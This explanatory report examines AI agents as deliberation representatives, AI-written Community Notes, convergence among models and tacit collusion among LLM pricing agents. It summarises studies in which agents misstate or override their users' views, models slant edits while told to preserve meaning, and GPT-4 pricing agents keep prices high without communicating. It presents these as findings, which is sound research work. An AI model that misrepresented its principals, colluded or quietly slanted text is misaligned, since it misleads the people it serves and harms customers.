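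The two judges also disagreed, most of all about the single AI asked to be specific. Claude preferred that AI's statement to the ordinary summary in 87% of its consistent verdicts, and GPT did in only 26%. Low and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that agents don't recognise the specific statement as theirs, but that holds only for the GPT judge. By the Claude judge's scores, the specific statement was nearly as representative as Habermolt's (0.87 against 0.93) and much more usable.

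### Broad agreement and usable wording

Low and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between representativeness and usability. On their usability scale, a call for AI systems to be transparent and accountable scores 2 because it doesn't name anyone who has to act. A rule that AI companies must publish documentation within 30 days of a release, with an independent audit every year, scores 4. Almost everyone can support the call for transparency and accountability, but the rule will lose people who think 30 days is too short or don't want an audit.

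In the residents' association, a statement scoring 2 might be that the site should serve the health and cultural life of the whole neighbourhood. Supporters of the clinic and the arts centre could both rank it highly. A statement scoring 4 would be that the association will lease the site to the health service by March for a clinic open five days a week. The first may get more support because it leaves the use of the site undecided, and whoever then turns it into a plan makes that decision instead of the group.

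In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys, two of Habermolt's builders, look back on the project and compare their process to a popularity contest that rewards bland statements. But both judges rated Habermolt's statements slightly more usable than the single AI's ordinary summary, so the contest between agents did not make the wording vaguer than one AI would have made it.

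One remedy in the paper is to have an AI rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. But this would return the most important choices to one writer after the vote. An association could instead ask for several specific versions and let the agents, or preferably the members, rank them.

### Eight users out of 91

Users can edit anything their agent has produced, including its memory, and the platform then recounts the rankings. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent run by Habermolt had ever revised one.

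In the few recorded complaints, users softened claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure, and added considerations that the agent had left out. One user asked for simpler language because they couldn't understand what their own agent had written. The sample is only 12 exchanges, and about half of the complaints followed an email asking users to review opinions that looked risky.

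The exaggeration may come partly from the platform, which instructs agents to open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however", and never present both sides. These rules keep agents from writing bland summaries, but they also make an agent sound confident when its user is hesitant.

Users could not always correct an opinion by complaining to their agent. One user objected to their agent's argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the historical point in its rewrite but still supported world government, and the user gave up. Two of the nine revisions that users saved included substantial passages they had added by hand.

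A user's edit usually updates the agent's memory, which affects later deliberations, but it doesn't change opinions the agent has already given in other deliberations. A user whose agent has misstated their views in twenty deliberations has to find and fix each one. The platform also can't distinguish a user correcting a mistake from one who has changed their mind.

### When nobody checks the advocate

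*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that most users left their agent's opinions alone because the opinions were accurate. Fell helped 12 people in the UK build agents that represented their views on household energy. The participants corrected their agents during an interview, and 10 later strongly agreed that the agent represented them well. But when Fell gave the people and the agents new questions, the match between their answers was mixed. The agents never gave a neutral answer, though some people did, and the agents were more likely to express strong views. Some agents took the opposite side from their users on whether to slow down electric car charging when renewable power is scarce, and in every such case the agent was in favour and the user was against.

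Some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds. The topic was unfamiliar, so some had probably not settled on a view. Twelve people are also too few to estimate how common this is. Still, users can be happy with an agent that represents them badly, as people with weaker agents were in Anthropic's market.

Errors matter most when they favour the same option. Suppose 50 of the 90 residents want the arts centre and 40 want the clinic, but the agents misreport ten of the arts centre's supporters as favouring the clinic. The clinic then wins by 50 to 40. Six of the ten would have to correct their agents to reverse the result, but only about one would if they did so at the same rate as Habermolt's users.

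One model could easily produce errors like these. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had four AI models vote on contested policies on behalf of 100 invented American voters. When the models predicted how each voter would vote, their answers matched their own default answers 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. When they decided what would serve the voter's long-term interests, the match rose to 72% to 83%, and support for more immigration went from 59% to 92%. Habermolt tells its agents to express the user's opinion, not their own, and to admit when they have no clear indication of what the user thinks. But an agent with little in its memory about a topic could easily fill the gap with its own judgement of what the user ought to want.

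An unchecked agent can therefore bring back the framing power it was supposed to limit. With the Habermas Machine, people wrote the opinions and cast the final votes, and AI wrote the drafts. On Habermolt, AI does all three when users stay away. The site's hosted agents all run on the same model and follow the same instructions, so 159 authors may be less independent than they look. Low and Duys acknowledge that an agent nobody revises stops representing its user and instead "reflects the firm that built its foundation model".

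The interview can steer people too. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. The same parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The user has no rival interviewer to compare the agent with.

Reading the agents' discussion may not reveal a problem either, because a courteous, well-argued exchange may leave the disagreement unaddressed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents and found them about as respectful and well argued as human deliberation. But the discussions did little to bring the agents' preferences into line with their reasons, and the small gains came mostly on practical questions.

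Habermolt tries to bring users back with a weekly email about the opinion from their agent that they are most likely to dispute. An AI picks that opinion by comparing the agent's actions with the agent's memory of the user. This can catch an agent that departs from its memory, but if the memory is wrong, an opinion that matches it will seem unlikely to be disputed.

Low and Duys think people would check more often if the results mattered to them, which is plausible for residents deciding about a site on their own street. The association could also pick 15 of the 90 members at random and ask them to write down their position before they see what their agent said. If the agents had misreported ten members' positions, the sample would include at least one of those members about 86% of the time, and the association could then ask everyone to review their agent before the vote. These checks would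 use up some of the time that the agents save members.

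## Rival AI writers judged by people who usually disagree: Community Notes

Habermolt's agents write the drafts and vote on them, often while their users are away. In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X (formerly Twitter), both people and AI systems write short notes that add context to misleading posts, but only people vote on them. Several writers can propose notes for the same post, so the programme gives some evidence of what happens when a crowd chooses between rival AI writers.

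### How a note reaches a post

Community Notes contributors must have used X for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have a clean record with the site (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, 2026). They can propose a note on any post, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, the public sees a note only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. If no note meets that standard, the post appears without one.

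Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the scoring algorithm:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1. In the formula, μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, and iᵤ is how generous rater u is compared with everyone else. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, the rater will tend to like the note. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Even so, the viewpoints closely match people's positions on the left or right, as Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

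The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures how much people like the note beyond what their viewpoints explain. X's published rules for the core model have set the display threshold at 0.40, but X has added other models and conditions and can change the number. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes on the same post. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have −1. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.4. Note P mocks the post's author, and one side loves it. Note Q gives the official figure.

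| Note | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Average from everyone | Note's viewpoint | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | +0.5 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.025 | 0.425 |

For P, the formula must satisfy 1 = 0.4 + iₙ + fₙ and 0 = 0.4 + iₙ − fₙ, so iₙ is 0.1 and fₙ is 0.5. The two notes have almost the same average rating, but only Q passes the threshold. A larger majority would not help P in this simplified version. If 95 of the 100 raters favored it, its average would rise to 0.95, but its score would stay at 0.10.

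This would be a useful protection in the residents' association. If most residents supported the clinic, they could vote for whichever of two mediators' summaries favored their side. Under X's rule, that summary would also need support from people who usually disagree with them.

The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and Li and Bakker explain that this pull is just as strong when a note has few ratings to offset it. Suppose the pull has the same effect as two extra ratings that match the prediction for a note with a score of 0. Q's score would then be about 0.42 with 100 ratings but 0.35 with ten, so the same note would succeed or fail depending on how many people rated it.

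Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that another weakness of the Community Notes model is that it gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, so somebody who checks the sources counts no more than somebody who doesn't.

### When the two sides won't agree

The rule that blocks partisan notes can also block accurate ones. In the example, a correct note scores 0.20 if one side rates it 1.0 and the other rates it 0.2 because the fact is inconvenient.

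*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* is a first-hand account by an election researcher who runs an AI writer on Community Notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral election, influential accounts claimed that the count had been rigged. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed this. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none passed. The researcher also cites a study of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries, which found that Community Notes struggled to surface corrections on polarising subjects and attributed this to the algorithm's design.

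More competition between writers can't solve this, because every draft faces the same raters. A better draft may persuade a few more of them, but the researcher found that raters often reject notes that go beyond the post's specific claim, for example by explaining how common voter fraud is overall. The post's author therefore keeps some framing power, because a note can correct the post's claim more easily than it can change the subject.

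A missing note leaves a post as it was, which is usually tolerable. An association that adopted the same rule could end up with no agreed statement about its site, and the site would stay empty. Members who never wanted to build could bring this about by rating every proposal as unhelpful.

### How an AI earns the right to write

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs it, so they are assessing their own system.

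Anyone can run an AI writer through an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and does not already belong to a contributor. The owner signs up for the service, accepts the developer terms and submits notes that nobody rates yet. X's software then checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether raters would find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has shown to the public, and no more than 30% can score below the 5th percentile.

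Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes for people to rate, and 19 of those are still active. Of the rest, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 5 failed the prediction test, and 15 passed but never published anything.

After that, the number of notes a writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (shown − rejected) ÷ (shown + rejected + undecided)

The number of notes an AI can submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. The limit is 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10%, 200 at 15%, and 500 at 20% or more. Among human notes with at least ten ratings or a final verdict, raters accept 10.4% and reject 9.0%. An AI with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit about five notes a day.

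The quota keeps careless writers from flooding raters with notes, but it also rewards choosing easy subjects. The election researcher's bot has started writing about health because its notes on harmless topics, such as the causes of body odour, earn helpful status far more easily than its notes on elections. An AI mediator rewarded for how often a group accepted its summaries would have a similar incentive to avoid subjects that divide the group.

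### How AI notes compare with human ones

Within a year, AI writers were producing a large share of Community Notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of the notes proposed between September 2025 and March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw, according to the news site Indicator. In June, SpaceXAI's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown.

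Two studies give opposite answers about whether AI notes succeed more often than human ones.

| Study | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes by either kind of writer | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on posts that one AI writer covered | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Part of the explanation is that AI and human writers choose different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned, and those posts are more likely to attract raters, while people also write about posts that few others will see. Li and Bakker removed this advantage by comparing notes on the same posts. The AI writer they built and ran from November 2025 to January 2026 wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts.

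Their AI then had the opposite problem, because it had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Across the whole sample, the typical human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the typical AI note.

Individual raters gave the AI's notes higher scores than human ones. After adjusting for differences between notes and between raters, Li and Bakker estimate the gap at about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. They correctly describe the AI's notes as getting more positive ratings across the political spectrum, but almost all of the advantage came from the centre and the left.

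They also looked at 21,978 cases in which the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on one post. The ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases, the AI note's was higher in 15.8%, and the human note's was higher in 13.2%. With so many ties, this three-point scale may be too coarse for picking the better of two decent summaries.

Raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources and unbiased language. They were also more likely to mark AI notes as unnecessary (36.6% of negative or mixed ratings, against 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. R Street Institute also found this to be the most common complaint about AI notes. An AI mediator could make the same mistake by listing a member's sarcastic suggestion as an option.

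People and AI systems often don't compete for the same post. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, which leaves about 28% with both. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for another. But some contributors may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually writes one first. The figures fit any of these explanations.

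### More drafts for the same raters

AI can produce almost unlimited notes, but people still have to rate them. Before X admitted any AI writers, Li, De and colleagues warned that too many notes could overwhelm the raters, or spread their ratings so thinly that the most important notes lost support.

The election researcher saw something like this when a false rumour about a politician's health spread. Contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it, and only about 2% of those notes had reached the public when the researcher checked. The note from the researcher's bot got five ratings.

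Suppose 500 ratings are available for 100 notes. If people spread them evenly, each note gets five, and none reaches the ten it needs to be shown to the public. If people rate only ten of the notes, each of those gets 50, and a good one has a reasonable chance of being shown. With ratings spread evenly, adding 90 unneeded notes to those ten would stop the public from seeing any of them, even if all were accurate.

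Across the programme, about 87% of notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, according to the same account. But Miller and colleagues report that only 54% of undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had at least ten, so disagreement, as well as a lack of ratings, keeps many notes undecided.

AI writers may so far have used raters' time better than people have. The R Street Institute calculated that AI notes received 304 ratings for each one published, compared with 908 for human notes. In June, the Community Writer received 22% of all ratings and produced more than half of the published notes. But ratings that go to its notes are not available to other writers, and a writer that submits thousands of notes can affect its rivals' chances of being published even if raters prefer the rivals' notes.

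Even rejected notes can do some damage. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note claiming that a television clip of a Boston protest dated from 2017. The note was wrong and contributors never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. A group that publishes every mediator's draft for comparison takes a similar risk.

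### When extra options hurt

Psychologists have studied a related problem, choice overload, in which having more options makes people choose worse or give up. Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When Choice is Demotivating*, set up a supermarket tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display stopped 60% of the shoppers who passed it, compared with 40% for the smaller one. But only 3% of the people who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

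Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined the results of 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, argued that the effect depends on the circumstances, and that extra options tend to hurt when the options are hard to compare, the task is demanding, people are unsure what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

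On this evidence, a second mediator's summary probably wouldn't overload residents who already know which plan they prefer. But ten long, similarly worded statements about a site that most members have barely thought about would meet all four of Chernev and colleagues' conditions for overload.

The research applies less directly to Community Notes, because raters don't have to pick one note. They can rate as many as they like and ignore the rest. But a good note can still fail through the combined effect of thousands of separate decisions, even if no individual rater feels overloaded.

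### Who screens the drafts

The obvious remedy is to show raters fewer drafts, but then someone has to choose which ones. The Community Writer chooses them with a series of models. One predicts which posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of SpaceXAI's Grok then write drafts, and other models reject those they predict raters won't like. The table shows what happened to the posts on the largest list that X offers to AI writers, over four weeks in June 2026.

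| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Kept by the model that predicts which posts will get a published note | 116,649 |
| The AI drafted a note | 76,787 |
| The AI submitted a note | 8,981 |
| Raters approved a note | 946 |

People saw a note from this writer on about 12% of the posts for which it had written a draft. Software screened out the rest, much as the Habermas Machine's simulated election discards most drafts before the group votes. The screening models learned from past ratings, so they probably discard mostly weak notes, but they also discard some promising subjects. Before the screening, the writer's list of posts included 73.4% of those on which human notes eventually succeeded. Afterwards it included 55.8%, a loss of about a quarter.

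The Community Writer also deletes its own notes if a model predicts that they will fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves other raters' time but gives the earliest raters much more influence. A note that a few partisans rate poorly at first may disappear before anyone else can support it.

Li, De and colleagues suggest using software to group nearly identical notes and show raters a small, varied selection. This would work well for five versions of one argument, but whoever configures the software also decides which differences are too small to matter. If it grouped "a clinic" with "a clinic that keeps the oak trees", the residents might never see the version that protected the trees.

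Another option is to merge the drafts. X began testing this in February 2026 with Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts one note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok writes new versions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 211,850 pieces of feedback on notes for 10,600 posts. The notes generally improved with people's suggestions, and improved most when a suggestion challenged the previous draft's main claim.

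But Collaborative Notes reached the public less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues think a lack of ratings is a major reason. The notes also mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, so some of those posts may have been less visible or harder to write about.

Merging also brings back the single writer. Grok often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely subjective judgements about whether a note was appropriate. That may be sensible in a fact-checking programme, but most disagreements in the residents' association are about judgement. A member who objected to building at all could find that the merged text included everyone's corrections but left out her objection.

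Li, De and colleagues also propose helping raters instead of reducing their options. One AI could argue against a note and another could defend it, as in AI debate, and the rater would decide which is right. This might make each rating more accurate, but it would also give raters more to read.

### What X still decides

Raters choose between the notes, but AI writers can only request posts from lists that X compiles based on people's requests. The smallest list averages 428 posts a day and contains posts that several users have explicitly asked to have checked. The largest averages more than 24,000 and accepts weaker signals, such as one person asking Grok whether a post is true. Even the largest list missed more than a quarter of the posts on which human notes succeeded. A misleading post that everybody likes may never be listed, because nobody has a reason to question it.

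These lists also favour established writers. New writers get only the smallest list, where the typical post is about ten hours old, while writers with a strong enough record get the largest, where it is about three hours old. Early notes collect more ratings, and good ratings give a writer more access, so a newcomer with better notes could still struggle to catch up. In June, the Community Writer submitted the first note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer.

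X also writes the scoring algorithm and sets the threshold. Raising the threshold would remove the notes that only just bridge the two sides, and lowering it would let in more partisan ones. X publishes the code and data, which makes its decisions easier to check than those of most platforms. Li and Bakker could recalculate the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18. But outsiders can't change the threshold.

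The company that sets these rules also runs the largest competitor. Miller and colleagues point out that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its rivals, faces the same quotas, and has open code. It could lose to a rival on a particular post, but SpaceXAI decides what its rivals may train on. X prohibits others from using its content to train a foundation or frontier model, while SpaceXAI gave one version of Grok special training on Community Notes data.

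An association would have the same problem if it bought its voting software from the company that supplied one of its mediators. It could avoid this by having its members set the threshold and approve the list of questions before they know which mediator will benefit.

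## When rival AIs agree with one another

Members can set fair rules for a contest between two mediators and still gain nothing from it if both mediators leave out the clinic. This could happen through convergence, where separate AI systems produce the same ideas or slant without agreeing to, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. The mediators could also be colluding.

Suppose the second mediator could win the members' trust by pointing out that the first list omits the clinic. A mediator that has converged with its rival doesn't notice the omission, while a colluding mediator notices but keeps quiet, because the rival might expose the colluder's omissions next time. The members see the same two lists either way, but the two problems need different remedies. A reward for spotting omissions might end the collusion, but it does little for a mediator that can't see what is missing.

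### The cost of a shared blind spot

When mediators tend to agree with one another, a group can gain less by adding more of them. In an invented example, each mediator leaves out the clinic 20% of the time. The table shows how often all of them leave it out if their mistakes are unrelated, and if half of each mediator's omissions come from a blind spot that all the models share.

| Mediators | Unrelated mistakes | Half the omissions shared |
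|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

Even with a shared blind spot, a second mediator nearly halves the risk. Three more add almost nothing.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

How much real models have in common is hard to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, October 2025) argues that models from different makers keep arriving at the same ideas. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had put to a chatbot and studied more than 70 models. For the similarity tests, each model answered 100 of the requests 50 times each. The researchers converted the answers to vectors with a sentence encoder and compared them using cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

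Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

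The researchers gave one reference point for these scores, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original study's data, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, which they treat as the original study's threshold for convergence. The 20% figure comes from sorting the answers by idea with a language model, and the 32% figure from sorting them with clustering software.

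Some convergence remains after this test. In the original study, about 61% of pairs had similarity scores above 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But both answers in each of those pairs came from the same model. Rival mediators would run on different models, and the lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is no higher than the typical score for different ideas.

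Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how often each metaphor appeared. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver. In answers that the original researchers shared from 43 of their models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than the two main groups originally described. This is hardly reassuring for a group that relies on rival mediators, because two models that each choose the river four times out of five will usually agree.

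Time was an extreme example because it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. The studies therefore can't show whether models repeat one another more than people do.

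Mediation also differs from the creativity research because two accurate summaries of the same ninety comments should resemble each other, so a high similarity score isn't necessarily a fault. The concern is that both might leave out the same comments. A residents' association can check this more easily than the researchers could check creativity, because it has the members' original words.

Software that chooses between drafts may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers and found that reward models and AI judges both matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed. The Habermas Machine uses this kind of reward model to simulate its members' votes. Even if two mediators wrote different summaries, an AI judge would be least reliable on the questions that divided the members.

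### Edits that lean the same way

Editing gives clearer evidence of a shared slant, because researchers can compare the edited text with the original. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested nine models from five families: Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen. They gave them posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, and instructed the models to write or improve a post without changing its meaning. Classifiers scored the position of each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

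The model families shifted posts in largely similar directions. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, the models tended to shift posts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty. The main analysis included only edits that left a post on its original side of the issue, so these shifts strengthened or weakened a position without reversing it, and a writer could easily miss them.

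An association might screen for slanted advocates by asking each model which plan it prefers, but this would catch only some slants. The correlation between models' stated opinions and the direction of their edits was moderate, at 0.41. On atheism, the models stated a favourable opinion but tended to edit posts against it.

Small edits can add up as people read and respond to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues worked this out in a model in which people repeatedly update their opinions after reading AI-edited posts:

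long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight people give their original opinion, and m is the share of an expressed opinion that survives the edit. The edit pulls the rest towards a fixed position. The formula assumes that the AI edits everyone's posts, and that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others.

Suppose the residents' average opinion of building on the site is 0.5, and an AI editor moves every comment a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The immediate shift is 0.02. If λ is 0.2 and m is 0.9, the long-run shift is 0.057, almost three times as large. If half the residents use that editor and the other half use one that moves comments a tenth of the way towards 0.3, the two effects cancel and the average stays at 0.5. If both editors move comments towards 0.7, the shift is the same as if the association had only one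 supplier. The theory of competing advisers has the same limitation, since it requires the advisers' biases to offset one another.

In simulations on real social network data, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. No people took part, so the result depends on how well the model describes how opinions spread.

Instructions can also change a model's slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which asks Grok to give context for a post, and tested it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed its position and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims backed its position and 4% opposed it.

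They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that called for "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference in how Grok treated the two sides was no longer statistically significant. The exact percentages may not carry over to other subjects, because the posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, and another AI model classified the claims. But one sentence from the platform was enough to create a slant. Two mediators from different makers could therefore lean the same way if an association hired them through a platform that gave both the same instructions.

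### Representatives that sound alike

The representatives on Habermolt should differ more than rival mediators do, because each is meant to speak for a different person. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions were within each deliberation.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own agent, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| An agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
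| After an interview with the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all the agents in that deliberation had substantial records of their users, so a lack of information doesn't explain the repetition. Across the site, agents with longer records wrote slightly less distinctive opinions.

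Low and colleagues think the similarity comes from how language models respond to these topics, because agents users ran elsewhere were no more varied than Habermolt's own. But they only presume that the outside agents ran on a wider range of models. People who sign up for a site like this may also share many opinions. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need opinions the users had written themselves.

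Agents representing different people can also agree too easily. Before Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets, they ran 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote rules for groups of cooperating AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The people they represented were simulated and readily accepted the results, so the experiment can't show whether the agents gave in or had nothing to argue about. Agents representing the clinic's supporters and the arts centre's supporters could agree at once on a vague statement, then disagree when they had to divide the floor space.

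Early studies found that agents could drift from their assigned views. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024), agents playing Republicans and Democrats debated divisive subjects and generally conformed to the underlying model's biases, even when these conflicted with their assigned identities. A year later, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* reported attitude shifts in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models. Newer models may hold an assigned position better, and the rule that kept debaters to one line of argument in the debate experiments would also help.

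### How sellers can collude without talking

Rival AIs can converge without any motive, but whether they collude depends on what each expects the others to do. Economists have studied collusion mostly in markets, where sellers can keep prices high without ever discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers. If all of them charge the competitive price of 1.33, each earns 0.08 per round. If all charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round. But if the others respond by returning to competitive prices for good, the seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round, so the cut loses money if two or more rounds remain. Each seller can work this out alone, so high prices can last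 without the sellers communicating.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that AI agents can reach this outcome on their own. In their main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents saw past prices but could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate or that their rival was an AI. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

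The wording of the instructions made a large difference. A version that repeated the goal of long-run profit produced profits close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower when the agents were also told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its prices higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The effect was modest, but it shows that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. They later found similar results with GPT-5.2 and with firms using different kinds of pricing agent.

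Rivals can also avoid competing by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), firms run by AI chose how much of two products to sell, and each cut back on the product its rival could make more cheaply. Two advocates could divide an argument in a similar way, with the clinic's advocate discussing only health and the arts centre's discussing only culture. Riker's principles predict the same pattern from advocates who have no agreement with each other, so members could not infer collusion from it.

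Similar habits can make collusion easier. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price. Four copies of one model therefore converged on a price from the start, and then only had to avoid undercutting one another. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, and the agents described the result as stable cooperation. But this was so far above the most profitable price that each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. It was not successful collusion, because it harmed the sellers as well as the customers.

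### Which differences break collusion

Having sellers use different models helps less than one might expect. The table shows the average share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers captured in some of Lee's markets.

| Sellers | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 73% |
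| One each of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT | 2% |

Four GPT agents captured none of the gap, but only because most of their markets drifted to prices above the monopoly level. Two makers could be worse for customers than one, as in the Gemini and Claude market. Only the market with all four models was significantly worse at colluding than the average of the single-model markets, and that difference was no longer significant after Lee corrected for making seven such comparisons (p = 0.117). Markets with GPT agents also rarely settled on a stable price, so the cause may be GPT's behaviour rather than the number of makers. All the models were cheap versions with little or no reasoning, and stronger ones might behave differently.

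Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested other differences between agents. Two agents running on the same version of DeepSeek-R1, both with long-run goals, priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent prioritized immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about the other's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered it, to 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

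The number of sellers also affected prices, though not linearly. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Adding a third mediator might therefore do nothing to prevent collusion, and five mediators would give the members a lot to read.

### Whether advocates could collude

Tacit collusion needs rivals who expect to meet again, can see what the others did, and all gain if everyone holds back. Two advocates arguing over a one-off decision don't meet these conditions. A vote that moves from the arts centre to the clinic helps one advocate exactly as much as it hurts the other, and there is no later round in which to retaliate. AI debaters trained against each other do meet many times, but they can't both gain by holding back as long as one side's win is the other's loss.

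Neither advocate would gain by mentioning the oak trees, so both would still avoid the subject even without colluding. A threat of retaliation matters only when an advocate would gain by raising a subject the other avoids.

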